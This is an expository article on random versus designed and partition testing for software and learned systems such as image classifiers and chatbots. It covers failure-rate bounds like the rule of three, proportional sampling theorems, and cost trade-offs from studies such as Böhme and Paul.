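# Random testing and designed tests for finding defects in learned systems

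## Random and designed tests, and how failures are counted

Random testing and designed testing are two ways to choose inputs for checking a computer system before people rely on it. In random testing, a tester draws inputs independently from a stated distribution, without regard to where failures are likely. In designed testing, also called systematic testing, the tester chooses inputs by a rule that uses information about the system, its inputs or its past failures. Software engineers have compared the two since the 1980s. The comparison now also matters for learned systems, such as image classifiers, driving policies and chatbots, which get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

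Suppose a phone app names the animal in a photograph. To test it at random, a tester could sample 1,000 of the photographs users upload, label each with the right animal, and count the app's errors. In a designed test, the tester could instead choose photographs the app seems likely to get wrong, such as night shots, animals behind fences and species that look alike.

Researchers have developed several methods for designing tests. Partition testing divides the inputs into classes that do not overlap and tests each class, though Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found little difference between it and random testing in most of their simulations. Adaptive random testing draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from the tests already run. Other methods aim to increase coverage, the share of some listed items, such as neurons or regions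 of a scene, that a set of tests has exercised. Others train a failure predictor, also called a surrogate model, which takes little compute to run and learns from past test results to predict which untried inputs will fail. All of these methods work within a test budget, the number of tests, hours or labels available to the tester.

### Why a defect is a class of inputs

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can usually trace it to some line of code. Nobody can do that with the animal app, because its code mostly multiplies and adds, and the reason it calls a fox a dog is spread over millions of numerical weights, none of which is wrong on its own. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that nobody can foresee a deep-learning system's behaviour by reading its source code. *Path Analysis for Effective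 Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts networks with regular programs and notes that a single misclassification does not by itself imply a bug, since nobody expects a classifier to be right every time.

A failure is one input on which the system behaves wrongly, such as a blurred photograph of a fox that the app calls a dog. A defect class is a describable group of inputs on which the system tends to fail for a common reason, such as photographs of foxes at night. A developer can do little with a single failure, but can respond to this defect class by collecting more night photographs and retraining, or by warning users.

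Some researchers stay closer to the old meaning of a bug. *TopoMap* (2025) repeats a definition of a deep-learning fault as an inadequacy caused by a human mistake during development or training. That may be right for someone repairing the training code, but a tester who sees only photographs and answers cannot apply it. *TopoMap* also notes that earlier studies of such faults had not characterised the regions of input that trigger them.

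Faults in ordinary software aren't sharply defined either. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) argue that a fault has no unique identity, because programmers name it after the change that fixed it and countless other changes would have fixed it too. They refer instead to a failure region, a set of failing inputs that some change fixes exactly. A defect class in a learned system is a failure region without exact boundaries. Retraining on night photographs will probably fix some of the failures on them, miss others, and perhaps cause errors on a few daylight photographs that the system used to get right. Frankl and colleagues assumed that fixes don't cause new failures, which is a reason for care in applying their results to learned systems.

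### Where the inputs come from and who checks the answers

The failure rate, written θ, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution causes a failure. The distribution has to be stated because changing it changes θ, even if the system stays the same. For most purposes, the relevant distribution is the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits this idea to John Musa's 1993 work on software and applies it to neural networks.

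People often take "random" to mean uniform sampling, in which every possible input is equally likely. This is a sensible default for a function of two integers, but not for the animal app, because a uniform draw over all combinations of pixels almost always produces coloured static. Testers of learned systems therefore sample uniformly from something smaller, such as the pictures in a dataset or the settings of a driving simulator. Even then, the sample can be far from real use. A uniform draw over weather settings, for example, produces as much fog as sunshine. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, say that software testers typically want uniform coverage of inputs and outputs, while the developer of an AI system wants to cover what users will actually do with it.

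A failure on a designed test should count only if the input is valid, meaning that it could occur in use and a competent system could handle it. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but the animal app has no such check and will return the name of an animal even for a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella require that a person be able to confidently give the input a label from the system's own domain. They ran five programs that generate test images and found that 84% of the images passed automated validity checks. But the generators did not always preserve the expected label (a digit altered enough may have become another digit), and the automated checks agreed with human judges only 78% of the time. A study that doesn't check validity can count the test's own mistakes as failures of the system.

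The oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. It may be a human label, a rule, or a crash detector in a simulator. Human oracles are slow and cost money. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 people recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Two of them looked at each generated image and either named its class or rejected it as invalid. This is especially a problem for random testing, which needs many tests, and Hamlet and Taylor thought it impractical on a large scale unless a machine could judge the results. The oracle also affects θ. A stricter judge finds a higher rate of harmful answers in the same chatbot, so a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, as Kaur stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

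### Estimating how often a system fails, and finding failures to fix

People test a system either to estimate how often it will fail in use or to find failures so that someone can fix them. Much of the disagreement about random testing comes from mixing these two purposes. Frankl and colleagues call the first operational testing and the second debug testing. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call the first assessment testing and the second debug testing as well.

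Random draws from the operational profile are the natural choice for estimating θ, because the share of them that fail estimates it directly. If 30% of a hand-picked set of difficult photographs fail, the tester can infer almost nothing about how often the system will fail for users, unless the tester knows how the photographs were picked and can correct for it.

Testers looking for failures can use inputs from any source, and unusual ones are often best. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers who ignore the operational profile are likely to spend their budget on failures that are unrealistic or that users will hardly ever meet. Once the remaining failures are very rare, however, random tests have almost no chance of finding them. Frankl and colleagues concede that debug testing is then the only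 option with some hope of improving the system further, though it still could not demonstrate that the system had become that reliable.

### What a run of random tests can show

Suppose the app fails with probability θ on each random photograph. One test passes with probability 1 − θ. If the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

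1 − (1 − θ)^n.

Now turn the question round. A tester has run n tests and seen no failure. How large could θ still be? The usual answer takes the largest θ at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very nearly −θ, and so

θ ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

If n random tests turn up no failures, the tester has 95% confidence that the failure rate θ is below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such runs. For 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.3%.

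To rule out a rate of 1%, the rule requires 300 clean tests, which is close to the exact figure of 299 that Kaur gives for chatbot prompts. Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for any series of more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

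At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.6. Hamlet and Taylor therefore calculate that it takes about 4.6 million failure-free tests to show that a program fails less than once in a million runs. These calculations assume that the tests are independent and come from the right distribution. A thousand photographs from the same ten users provide much less evidence than a thousand independent photographs.

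### Three defect classes and 1,000 photographs

A single θ hides what it is made of. Suppose the animal app has three defect classes. It fails on certain night photographs, which make up 1% of all uploads, on certain animals behind wire fences (0.1%), and on coral snakes, which it takes for harmless milk snakes (0.001%). No photograph belongs to more than one class. The tester labels 1,000 random uploads, and the detection formula, applied to each class in turn, gives these figures:

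| Defect class | Share of uploads | Expected failures in 1,000 tests | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night photographs | 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| Animals behind fences | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| Coral snakes | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

The expected number of distinct classes found is the sum of the last column, here 0.99996 + 0.632 + 0.010, or about 1.64 classes out of three. If each class scores 1 when a run reveals it and 0 when it doesn't, its average score over many runs is its chance of being found. The expected total is the sum of these averages, whether or not the classes turn up independently.

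The run should also produce about 11 failures, but ten of them would be night photographs from which the developer learns the same thing. The chance of finding the fence problem is somewhat better than 50%. The tester would need about 300,000 photographs for a 95% chance of finding at least one snake mistake.

If the developer fully repairs every class that the run reveals, the expected remaining failure rate is the sum of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n over the classes, where θᵢ is the share of uploads on which class i causes a failure. Frankl and colleagues use this formula for operational testing. Here it gives about 0.038%, down from 1.1% before testing, a 29-fold improvement that required 1,000 labels.

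The same sum is the average chance that the next upload reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, and Li and colleagues found a way to bound it from the test results alone, without knowing the classes in advance. Random testing has done very well by this standard, but the standard treats every failure as equally serious, including one that leads a user to pick up a venomous coral snake.

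### Four measures of success

Comparisons of testing methods mostly use four measures: the chance of finding any failure, the number of failures, the number of distinct kinds of failure, and the cost per failure. A method can easily do better than another on one measure and worse on a different one. Suppose a second tester gathers 1,000 night photographs and the app gets 20% of them wrong. This tester finds 200 failures, compared with 11 from random testing, but all 200 belong to one defect class, while random testing is expected to find 1.64 classes. Both methods are practically certain to find at least one failure, so the first measure doesn't distinguish them.

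Suppose a random upload costs 10 cents to label, and a night photograph costs 40 cents because someone has to find it first. The night tester then pays $2 per failure and the random tester about $9, but per distinct kind of failure, the night tester pays $400 and the random tester about $61.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, consider raw counts of failures highly misleading for this reason. They instead group failing images by visual features and treat each cluster as one underlying fault. This gave 319 faults for a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and 5,801 for one on the much larger ImageNet. A method's score is the number of distinct faults it finds divided by the smaller of the budget and the total number of faults. Their own method scored 0.75 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 100 images, so it found 75 distinct faults. This measure is closer to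 what a developer wants to know, but the clusters depend on the chosen features and settings, and different choices would have given a different total.

The chance of finding at least one failure can be a misleading way to compare testing methods, even when the only aim is a more reliable program. Frankl and colleagues built an example with one failure region that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and nineteen that each cause one once in 10,000. The designed tests often hit the common region but rarely hit the others. After 400 tests, random testing is more likely to have found a failure (69% against 64%). But once the developer has fixed whatever was found, the program tested with designed tests fails less often on average, in 0.226% of uses against 0.250%.

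The authors admit that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to get this result. They thought it easier to make the opposite mistake, using designed tests that keep exposing failures that hardly ever occur in use while missing a common one. Designed testing also loses its lead in their example. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 the randomly tested program fails 0.07% of the time, compared with 0.19% for the program given designed tests.

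## Does dividing the inputs into classes help?

Two textbooks of the late 1970s disagreed about random testing. Glenford Myers, in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), called it "probably the poorest" way to choose tests. Thayer, Lipow and Nelson, in *Software Reliability* (1978), recommended it for the final testing of a program. Partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes, seems as if it should easily beat random testing. The tester can use the specification or the code to define the classes, and can make sure that every feature of the program gets at least one test, while a random sample may miss a feature.

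Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the long debate over the two methods to these books. The disagreement was partly about the purpose of testing. Myers defined testing as running a program to find errors, while a tester at the final stage also wants to know how reliable the program has become. But Myers also made a claim about finding failures, which Duran and Ntafos (1984) checked in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*.

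### Twenty-five classes with one test in each

Duran and Ntafos simulated programs whose inputs fell into 25 or 50 classes of random size. Each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%. Otherwise, its failure rate was a random figure below 4.9%. Partition testing ran one test in each class, and random testing drew the same number of tests from all the inputs.

These assumptions seem to favour partition testing, which works best when classes are homogeneous. The inputs in a homogeneous class either all fail or all pass, so one test is enough to show which. The bad classes in the simulation were close to homogeneous.

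Partition testing did only slightly better than random testing. Hamlet and Taylor recount that with 25 classes, it took 32 random tests to match 25 partition tests on average. Duran and Ntafos noted that the seven extra tests could well take less effort than working out the classes.

Some arithmetic makes the result less surprising. If 25 classes are equally large, 25 random tests miss any given class with probability (1 − 1/25)^25, or about 36%, so they reach about 16 of the classes without anyone dividing the inputs. The chance that a simulated program had no bad class was 0.98^25, or about 60%. In those programs, both methods had to find failures in classes with low failure rates.

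### Hamlet and Taylor's attempts to widen the gap

Hamlet and Taylor found it hard to believe that the best systematic method was only slightly better than the worst one, and looked for conditions under which the two would differ more. In their first, very simple model, a program's inputs are divided into K equally large classes, each class gets one test, and all the failures lie in one class. That class holds 1/K of the inputs, so its failure rate is Kθ, where θ is the failure rate of the whole program. Partition testing runs one test in that class, so it finds a failure with probability Kθ. Random testing with K tests finds at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^K.

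The table gives random testing's chance of success divided by partition testing's. A dash marks a combination in which the bad class would need a failure rate above 100%.

| Classes | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | – | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 50 | – | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The ratio is lowest when Kθ = 1, which means every input in the bad class fails. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure, and random testing finds one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K. As K grows, the ratio falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In this model, random testing is therefore at least 63% as effective as partition testing. To get near that limit, a tester needs about 1/θ classes, which means thousands for a program that fails once in 10,000 uses.

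Hamlet and Taylor then went back to the model of Duran and Ntafos and varied its settings, mostly with 25 classes:

| What they varied | Range | Random testing's success relative to partition testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a class is bad | 1% to 30% | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Lowest failure rate in a bad class | 80% to 99% | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Highest failure rate in an ordinary class | 20% down to 1% | 0.98 down to 0.88 |
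| Both failure rates together | 80% and 20%, to 99% and 1% | 0.99 down to 0.85 |

Partition testing always did better than random testing, but never by much. The simulations were also rather noisy. For the original case of Duran and Ntafos, one table gives success rates of 0.75 for partition testing and 0.66 for random testing, while another gives 0.68 and 0.58. An exact calculation gives about 0.67 for partition testing, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

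Hamlet and Taylor suspected the problem lay in the model itself. Its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far too many for released software, and its classes were unrelated to where a tester might expect failures. When they made the classes with high failure rates smaller, so that random tests were less likely to land in them, the ratio fell as low as 0.77.

### Classes that random tests almost never reach

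A further experiment found a much larger difference between partition testing and random testing. It had "exposed" classes, which received practically all the random inputs, and "hidden" classes, which random inputs almost never reached. With 20 hidden and five exposed classes, one partition test in each, and an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 25 random tests have a 0.025% chance of finding a failure, regardless of the failure rates in the hidden classes.

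| Failure rate in the hidden classes | Partition testing's chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.20% |
| 0.001% | 0.025% (equal to random testing) |
| 0.0001% | 0.0070% |
| 0 | 0.0050% |

If a tenth of the inputs in the hidden classes fail, partition testing is about 3,500 times as likely as random testing to find a failure. If none of them fail, it is a fifth as likely, because it runs 20 of its 25 tests in classes with no failures.

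Homogeneity mattered much less. In a version with 24 hidden classes and one exposed class, Hamlet and Taylor let the failure rates of the bad classes range from 20% to 100% instead of 90% to 100%. This made partition testing at most 22% less effective. They concluded that partition testing gains only by testing more heavily where failures are likely, whereas Duran and Ntafos had treated homogeneity as the important factor. If Hamlet and Taylor are right, this also counts against methods that cover every part of a program evenly, regardless of which parts are likely to fail.

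They proposed suspicion testing, which gives extra tests to the routines most likely to contain faults. A routine might be suspect because the least experienced programmer wrote it, because it has failed before, because it changed late in the design, or because someone on the team is uneasy about it. Once the programmers have fixed the faults that these tests expose, there is no reason to expect to find more faults in the same input classes.

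The case for designed classes is strongest when a failure would be catastrophic. Hamlet and Taylor regard partition testing as the only way to test for failures so rare that users discover them only when it is too late. A tester can work backwards from the disaster to the events that could cause it, and build a class from those. Coral snakes would be such a class for the animal app. The app's mistake about them rarely appears in random uploads, but a tester who thinks of venomous snakes could find it with a few photographs from a field guide.

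But passing partition tests is weak evidence that a program is reliable, because even well-chosen classes don't make up for the small number of tests. One passed test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses, and even this assumes that the tests are as good as random ones.

Hamlet and Taylor also considered the stricter goal of showing that no failures remain. Dividing the inputs can make this harder, because keeping the chance of a hidden failure below 0.1% over 20 classes means keeping it below about 0.005% in each. In their calculations, partition testing needed many times more tests than random testing unless the tester accepted very low confidence. But they had doubts about the model behind these calculations, including its assumption that tests are independent samples of everything the program can do.

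### Ten failing inputs among 10,000

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out with algebra what others had studied by simulation. If class i has failure rate θᵢ and gets nᵢ tests, partition testing finds at least one failure with probability

1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ,

where ∏ means that the terms for all the classes are multiplied together. The result depends on where the failures lie and on how the tester shares out the tests.

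If ten of a program's 10,000 possible inputs fail, 100 random tests find a failure with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. A tester who suspects a particular class of 100 inputs might instead give it 50 tests and spend the other 50 on the remaining 9,900 inputs. If all ten failing inputs are in the suspect class, they make up a tenth of it, and the probability of finding a failure rises to 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If all ten are outside it, the probability falls to 4.9%.

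| Division of the 100 tests | All failures in the class of 100 | All failures in the other 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 50 tests in each class | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| In proportion to size (1 and 99) | 10.0% | 9.5% |

The even split makes finding a failure ten times as likely if the suspicion is right and about half as likely if it is wrong. In this example, the suspicion needs only about a 5% chance of being right for the even split to beat random testing on average. This supports acting on fairly weak hunches, as long as some tests still go to the other inputs. But the example favors the tester, because the suspect class is small and would contain every failure if the suspicion were right. With 50 tests in a suspect class of 5,000 inputs, even a correct suspicion would give a 9.5% chance of finding a failure.

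As Chen, Tse and Yu point out, most of the conditions that Weyuker and Jeng found involve failure rates that nobody knows before testing. One exception is that if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. The two methods perform equally well if the failures are spread equally over the classes.

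### Sharing out tests in proportion to class size

Real classes are seldom equal in size. Path testing, for example, groups inputs that take the same route through the code, and some routes are taken by many more inputs than others. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended Weyuker and Jeng's work with a proportional sampling result, which holds for classes of unequal size as long as each class gets tests in proportion to its size. Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, considered this version more applicable because it doesn't require equal sizes.

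The proof is short. Suppose class i contains a share pᵢ of all inputs. Out of n tests, it gets n·pᵢ, and all n tests pass with probability

∏(1 − θᵢ)^(n·pᵢ) = [∏(1 − θᵢ)^pᵢ]^n.

The expression in square brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the pass rates in the classes. For random testing, the chance that all n tests pass is

(1 − θ)^n = [Σ pᵢ(1 − θᵢ)]^n,

and this time the brackets contain the weighted arithmetic mean of the same pass rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only if all the pass rates are equal. The partition tests are therefore no more likely to pass without a failure than the random ones. With two equally large classes that pass 80% and 100% of the time, for instance, one test in each misses the problem with probability 80%, while two random tests miss it with probability 0.9², or 81%.

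The theorem assumes that the classes don't overlap, that the tester draws independently and uniformly within each class, that both methods use the same number of tests, and that the proportions are exact. The tester doesn't need to know where the failures are. The proof also works with an operational profile if pᵢ is the probability that a user's input falls in class i and the tests within each class follow the profile too.

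Chen and Yu later proved the converse, that no other way of dividing tests among the classes is safe for every program. Any class that gets less than its share of the tests could contain all the failures, as did the 9,900 of the 10,000 inputs that got only 50 tests.

Proportional sampling can't do much better than random testing either. Both methods are expected to produce nθ failures, and the chance of finding at least one can't exceed nθ or 1, whichever is smaller. Random testing's chance is at least 1 − e^(−nθ), which is never less than 63% of that limit. Exact proportional sampling can therefore improve on random testing's chance by at most 58%, since 1/0.632 is about 1.58. In practice the gain is usually much smaller. In an experiment reported by Chen, Tse and Yu on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, testers made as many equal classes as they had tests and ran one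 test in each. The average improvement was about 7.5%, and the largest was 27%.

Ntafos returned to the subject in 1998, calling proportional sampling unrealistic and arguing that it forces partition testing to imitate random testing, which already spreads its tests in proportion on average. In his simulations the two methods mostly performed about the same, and going from 100 tests to 4,000 raised the chance of finding a failure only from 93% to 99.95%. Chen, Tse and Yu replied that there is little room for improvement when both methods succeed more than 90% of the time, and that in a safety-critical system the difference between 93% and 99.95% may be a matter of life and death. They added that partition testing runs at least one test in every class, so its chance of finding a failure is at least the failure rate of the worst class. Random testing doesn't guarantee this. The guarantee is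 an advantage if some small class has a very high failure rate, but the 58% limit supports Ntafos's view that exact proportions can add little.

The guarantee about small classes also conflicts with the theorem. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 inputs each form their own class and the other 9,950 form one large class. With 100 tests, proportional allocation would give each tiny class a hundredth of a test. If each gets a whole test instead, only 50 are left for the large class, and the chance of finding failures there drops to 4.9%, about half that of random testing. Chen, Tse and Yu recommend giving each class one test and then adding tests, one at a time, to whichever class has the lowest share of its inputs tested. This produces an exactly proportional allocation when one is possible, but random testing can still do better when it isn't.

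Proportional sampling also helps a tester estimate reliability. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, argued that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong. Chen, Tse and Yu use an idea from that paper, the equivalent failure rate, which is the failure rate at which random testing would do as well as a given set of partition tests. In the 10,000-input example, the program fails 0.1% of the time, but 50 tests in the right class are as likely to find a failure as 100 random tests of a program that fails 5.1% of the time. If partition tests find no failures, that puts an upper limit on the equivalent rate, but not necessarily on the real one. With exact proportional sampling, the equivalent rate is never lower than the real rate, so the rule of three still holds.

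### How much a tester has to know

In 1999 the statistician Gutjahr, who modelled failure rates as uncertain, reached a conclusion much more favourable to partition testing. Chen, Tse and Yu report that partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where k is the number of classes, if the failure rates of the classes are independent and have the same expected value. Suppose that each of 25 classes has a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs and otherwise fails on none, and that one class contains nearly all the inputs. One test in each class finds a failure with probability 22%. If 25 random tests are used instead, nearly all of them land in the large class, so the probability is only about 1%.

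Gutjahr's assumption of equal expected failure rates implies that a tiny class is as likely to be bad as an enormous one. This explains the apparent conflict with Hamlet and Taylor, since Gutjahr's tester does not know which class is bad. Under that assumption, an input from a tiny class is much more informative than another input from the enormous one. If failures are instead scattered evenly over all the inputs, extra tests in small classes gain nothing. The dispute is therefore about whether small classes fail more often than their size would suggest, which can't be determined by algebra for any particular program.

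*A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) describes a proof that, without information about where the failures lie, knowing the size, shape and orientation of failure regions can at best halve the number of tests needed to find the first failure. If the failures form a single block covering a thousandth of all inputs, random testing takes 1,000 tests on average to hit it. A tester who knows the block's exact size and shape can lay out a grid of 1,000 points that is bound to hit it, and will do so after about 500 tests on average. To do better, the tester needs some idea of the location, such as which parts of the input are more likely to fail. Chen, Kuo and colleagues see this as support for Hamlet and Taylor.

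### Proportional sampling without an oracle for each answer

*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) applied proportional sampling to metamorphic testing, which checks a program by comparing several of its answers with each other. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37.2 degrees can still run the program on 37.2 and −37.2 and check that the results differ only in sign, because sin(−x) = −sin(x). Revealing a failure takes a group of runs, so the old theorem does not apply directly to choosing the starting inputs.

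Zhou and colleagues proved a new version, both for choosing starting inputs and for choosing whole groups of runs. For starting inputs, they first proved it for two classes, then reduced any larger number to two by merging all the classes but one.

They tried the method on eight small programs, three written in Python and five taken from real Java projects. For these they had 184 mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate fault. Each method got three times as many tests as there were classes, and the researchers repeated each setting 30 times, with 1,000 runs each time. These were the average chances of detecting a fault when the methods chose starting inputs:

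| Program | Random selection | Proportional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 7.7% | 25.8% |
| Check for two dates on the same day | 6.3% | 27.9% |
| Line region | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| Mortgage rate | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Copying a sign | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Geometric sum | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| Parsing an integer | 99.95% | 99.94% |
| Convolution | 89.7% | 87.5% |

Proportional sampling did better than random selection on 47% of the mutants and worse on 6%, with no difference on the rest. When the methods chose groups of runs, the figures were 40% and 11%. When the methods chose starting inputs, proportional sampling did better than adaptive random testing on 45% of the mutants and worse on 1%.

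Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to rounding, since a class can't get a fraction of a test. The same rounding probably explains the largest gains. Detection more than tripled for the income-tax program, more than quadrupled for the date check, and rose by 71% for the line region. By the formulas in their paper, exact proportional sampling can improve on random selection by at most 58%. But their procedure gives every class at least one test, and the classes of the income-tax program differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so the smallest ones must have received far more than their share. The extra tests probably fell where some of the faults were, which would be the hidden-class effect again.

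How the tester defines the classes can matter as much as how many tests each class gets. When Zhou and colleagues chose groups of runs, rather than starting inputs, for the date check, proportional sampling detected 6.3% of the faults on average and random selection detected 6.2%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

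## How much test design may cost before random testing wins

Since Duran and Ntafos, most comparisons of partition testing with random testing have given both methods the same number of tests. But a tester usually has a fixed amount of time or money, and a designed test takes longer to produce because a person or a program must first analyse the specification, the code or earlier results. Böhme and Paul asked in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014) how much longer a designed test can take before random tests become the better use of the time. They gave fuller proofs and a large set of simulations in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015).

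### Perfect designed tests at a price

Their model divides a program's inputs into k homogeneous classes, each containing only inputs that fail or only inputs that pass. A random test takes one unit of time, which covers producing the input, running it and checking the answer. A designed test takes c units because it also requires analysis, but it always covers an untried class. The tester chooses among the untried classes at random, without knowing which are likely to fail, and after k designed tests knows which inputs fail.

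Böhme and Paul define a tester as having reached confidence x when the classes tried so far contain a share x of all inputs. This differs from the statistical confidence in the rule of three. At 90% confidence, the tester knows exactly how the program behaves on 90% of its inputs and nothing about the rest.

Each designed test covers 1/k of the inputs on average, so designed testing progresses at a steady rate. Random testing starts faster if c is above 1, but slows down as more tests land in classes already tried. Designed testing eventually catches up, but if c is large enough, random testing reaches x first.

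A short argument gives the limit on c. If a class holds a share p of the inputs, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). On average, the class therefore adds at most p·e^(−np) to the untested share. This is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n). With k classes, the expected untested share is at most k/(e·n), so random testing reaches x within

n = k / (e·(1 − x))

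tests. The designed tester needs x·k tests on average, which take c·x·k units of time. Random testing is therefore at least as fast whenever

c ≥ 1 / (e·x·(1 − x)).

The limit does not depend on the number of classes or their sizes. For x = 90%, it is 1/(2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a designed test can take at most about 41 milliseconds.

When all the classes are equally large, the exact limit is lower, at about −ln(1 − x)/x:

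| Confidence x | Limit on c, equal classes | Limit on c, classes of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 3,700 |

The result comes close to the higher limit only when the classes are very uneven in size. For 90% confidence, one class out of 1,000 would hold about 73% of the inputs and the other 999 would share the rest equally. Random testing then needs about 3,675 tests and designed testing 900. But a sensible designer who knew the size of the largest class would test it first and need only about 630 tests. A designed test could then take 58 milliseconds, instead of 41, before random testing wins. The limit therefore applies only to a tester who takes the classes in random order.

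### Finding the most errors in a fixed time

The second limit concerns a tester who wants to find as many failing classes as possible before time runs out. Suppose z of the k classes fail, and there is time for n random tests or n/c designed ones. The designed tests find z·n/(c·k) failing classes on average. If the smallest failing class holds a share q of the inputs, random testing finds at least z·[1 − (1 − q)^n]. The designed tests can keep up only if

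c ≤ (n/k) / [1 − (1 − q)^n].

When n is much smaller than 1/q, the right-hand side is close to 1/(k·q), which is the size of the average class divided by the size of the smallest failing one. In an example from Böhme and Paul, a program has a million paths, and one input in 100 million follows the rarest path, a hundredth of the average path's share. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester has an hour, designing tests for each path makes sense only if each test takes less than about a second.

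Designed tests have a much smaller advantage when the classes are all the same size. Suppose 15 of 1,000 equal classes fail and a designed test takes twice as long as a random one. In the first 800 units of time, random testing finds 8.3 failing classes on average and designed testing finds six. Designed testing catches up after about 1,600 units, when each method has found 12.

### Starting at random and then switching

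Since random tests do best early and designed tests do best late, Böhme and Paul combined them. Their hybrid runs random tests until the expected wait for a new class exceeds c tests, then switches to designed ones. With 1,000 equal classes and c = 2, it switches after finding 500 classes, which takes about 693 random tests. Designed tests then find the other 500 in 1,000 units of time, for a total of about 1,693. Designed testing alone would take 2,000 units, and random testing alone about 7,500.

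The hybrid assumes that switching takes no effort and that the tester can tell each random input's class. It also needs an estimate of how soon the next new class will appear. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed one from ecologists, who face the same problem when counting species. The usual estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new class is the number of classes seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. A tester whose designed tests take 20 times as much effort as random ones would switch when this chance falls below 1 in 20. Böhme checked such estimates on six open-source programs, using 8.2 months of machine time in total, and found them reasonably accurate.

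The 24,000 simulations covered both goals, all three methods and four ways of distributing the class sizes, with 1,000 runs of each combination. Each simulation had 1,000 classes, 20 of which failed. The hybrid usually did better than both other methods, and otherwise did about as well as the better one. Designed tests lost their advantage at a lower cost than the limit for reaching confidence x allows. At 99% confidence, they lost it at a cost of 7 or less, although the formula allows 37.

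In the most uneven distribution, a few classes were huge and most were tiny. Random testing found fewer than three of the 20 failing classes in 10,000 tests. Designed tests could have cost up to 100 times as much each and still found as many on the same budget. By the model's formula, the classes that random testing missed held only about 0.6% of the inputs. If users chose inputs uniformly, the 10,000 tests would therefore have covered almost everything users did, despite missing most of the failing classes.

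This result depends on how the simulations placed the errors. A tiny class was about as likely to fail as a large one, as Gutjahr also assumed, and this favours designed tests. No real method designs perfect tests, and each new test tends to cost more as fewer easy classes remain. Both facts lower the maximum cost at which designed tests still beat random testing.

### Chatbots that vary and classes that are only partly bad

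The model requires that the same input always give the same result. Böhme and Paul point out that a tester can sometimes ensure this by treating whatever causes the variation as part of the input. For a chatbot, this would mean fixing the random seed, which testers often can't do over the internet. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, instead ran each input several times and counted it as passing if at least half of the answers were right. That rule is reasonable for arithmetic questions but would be dangerous for rare harmful answers. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to some prompt 10% of the time, a tester needs 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing one.

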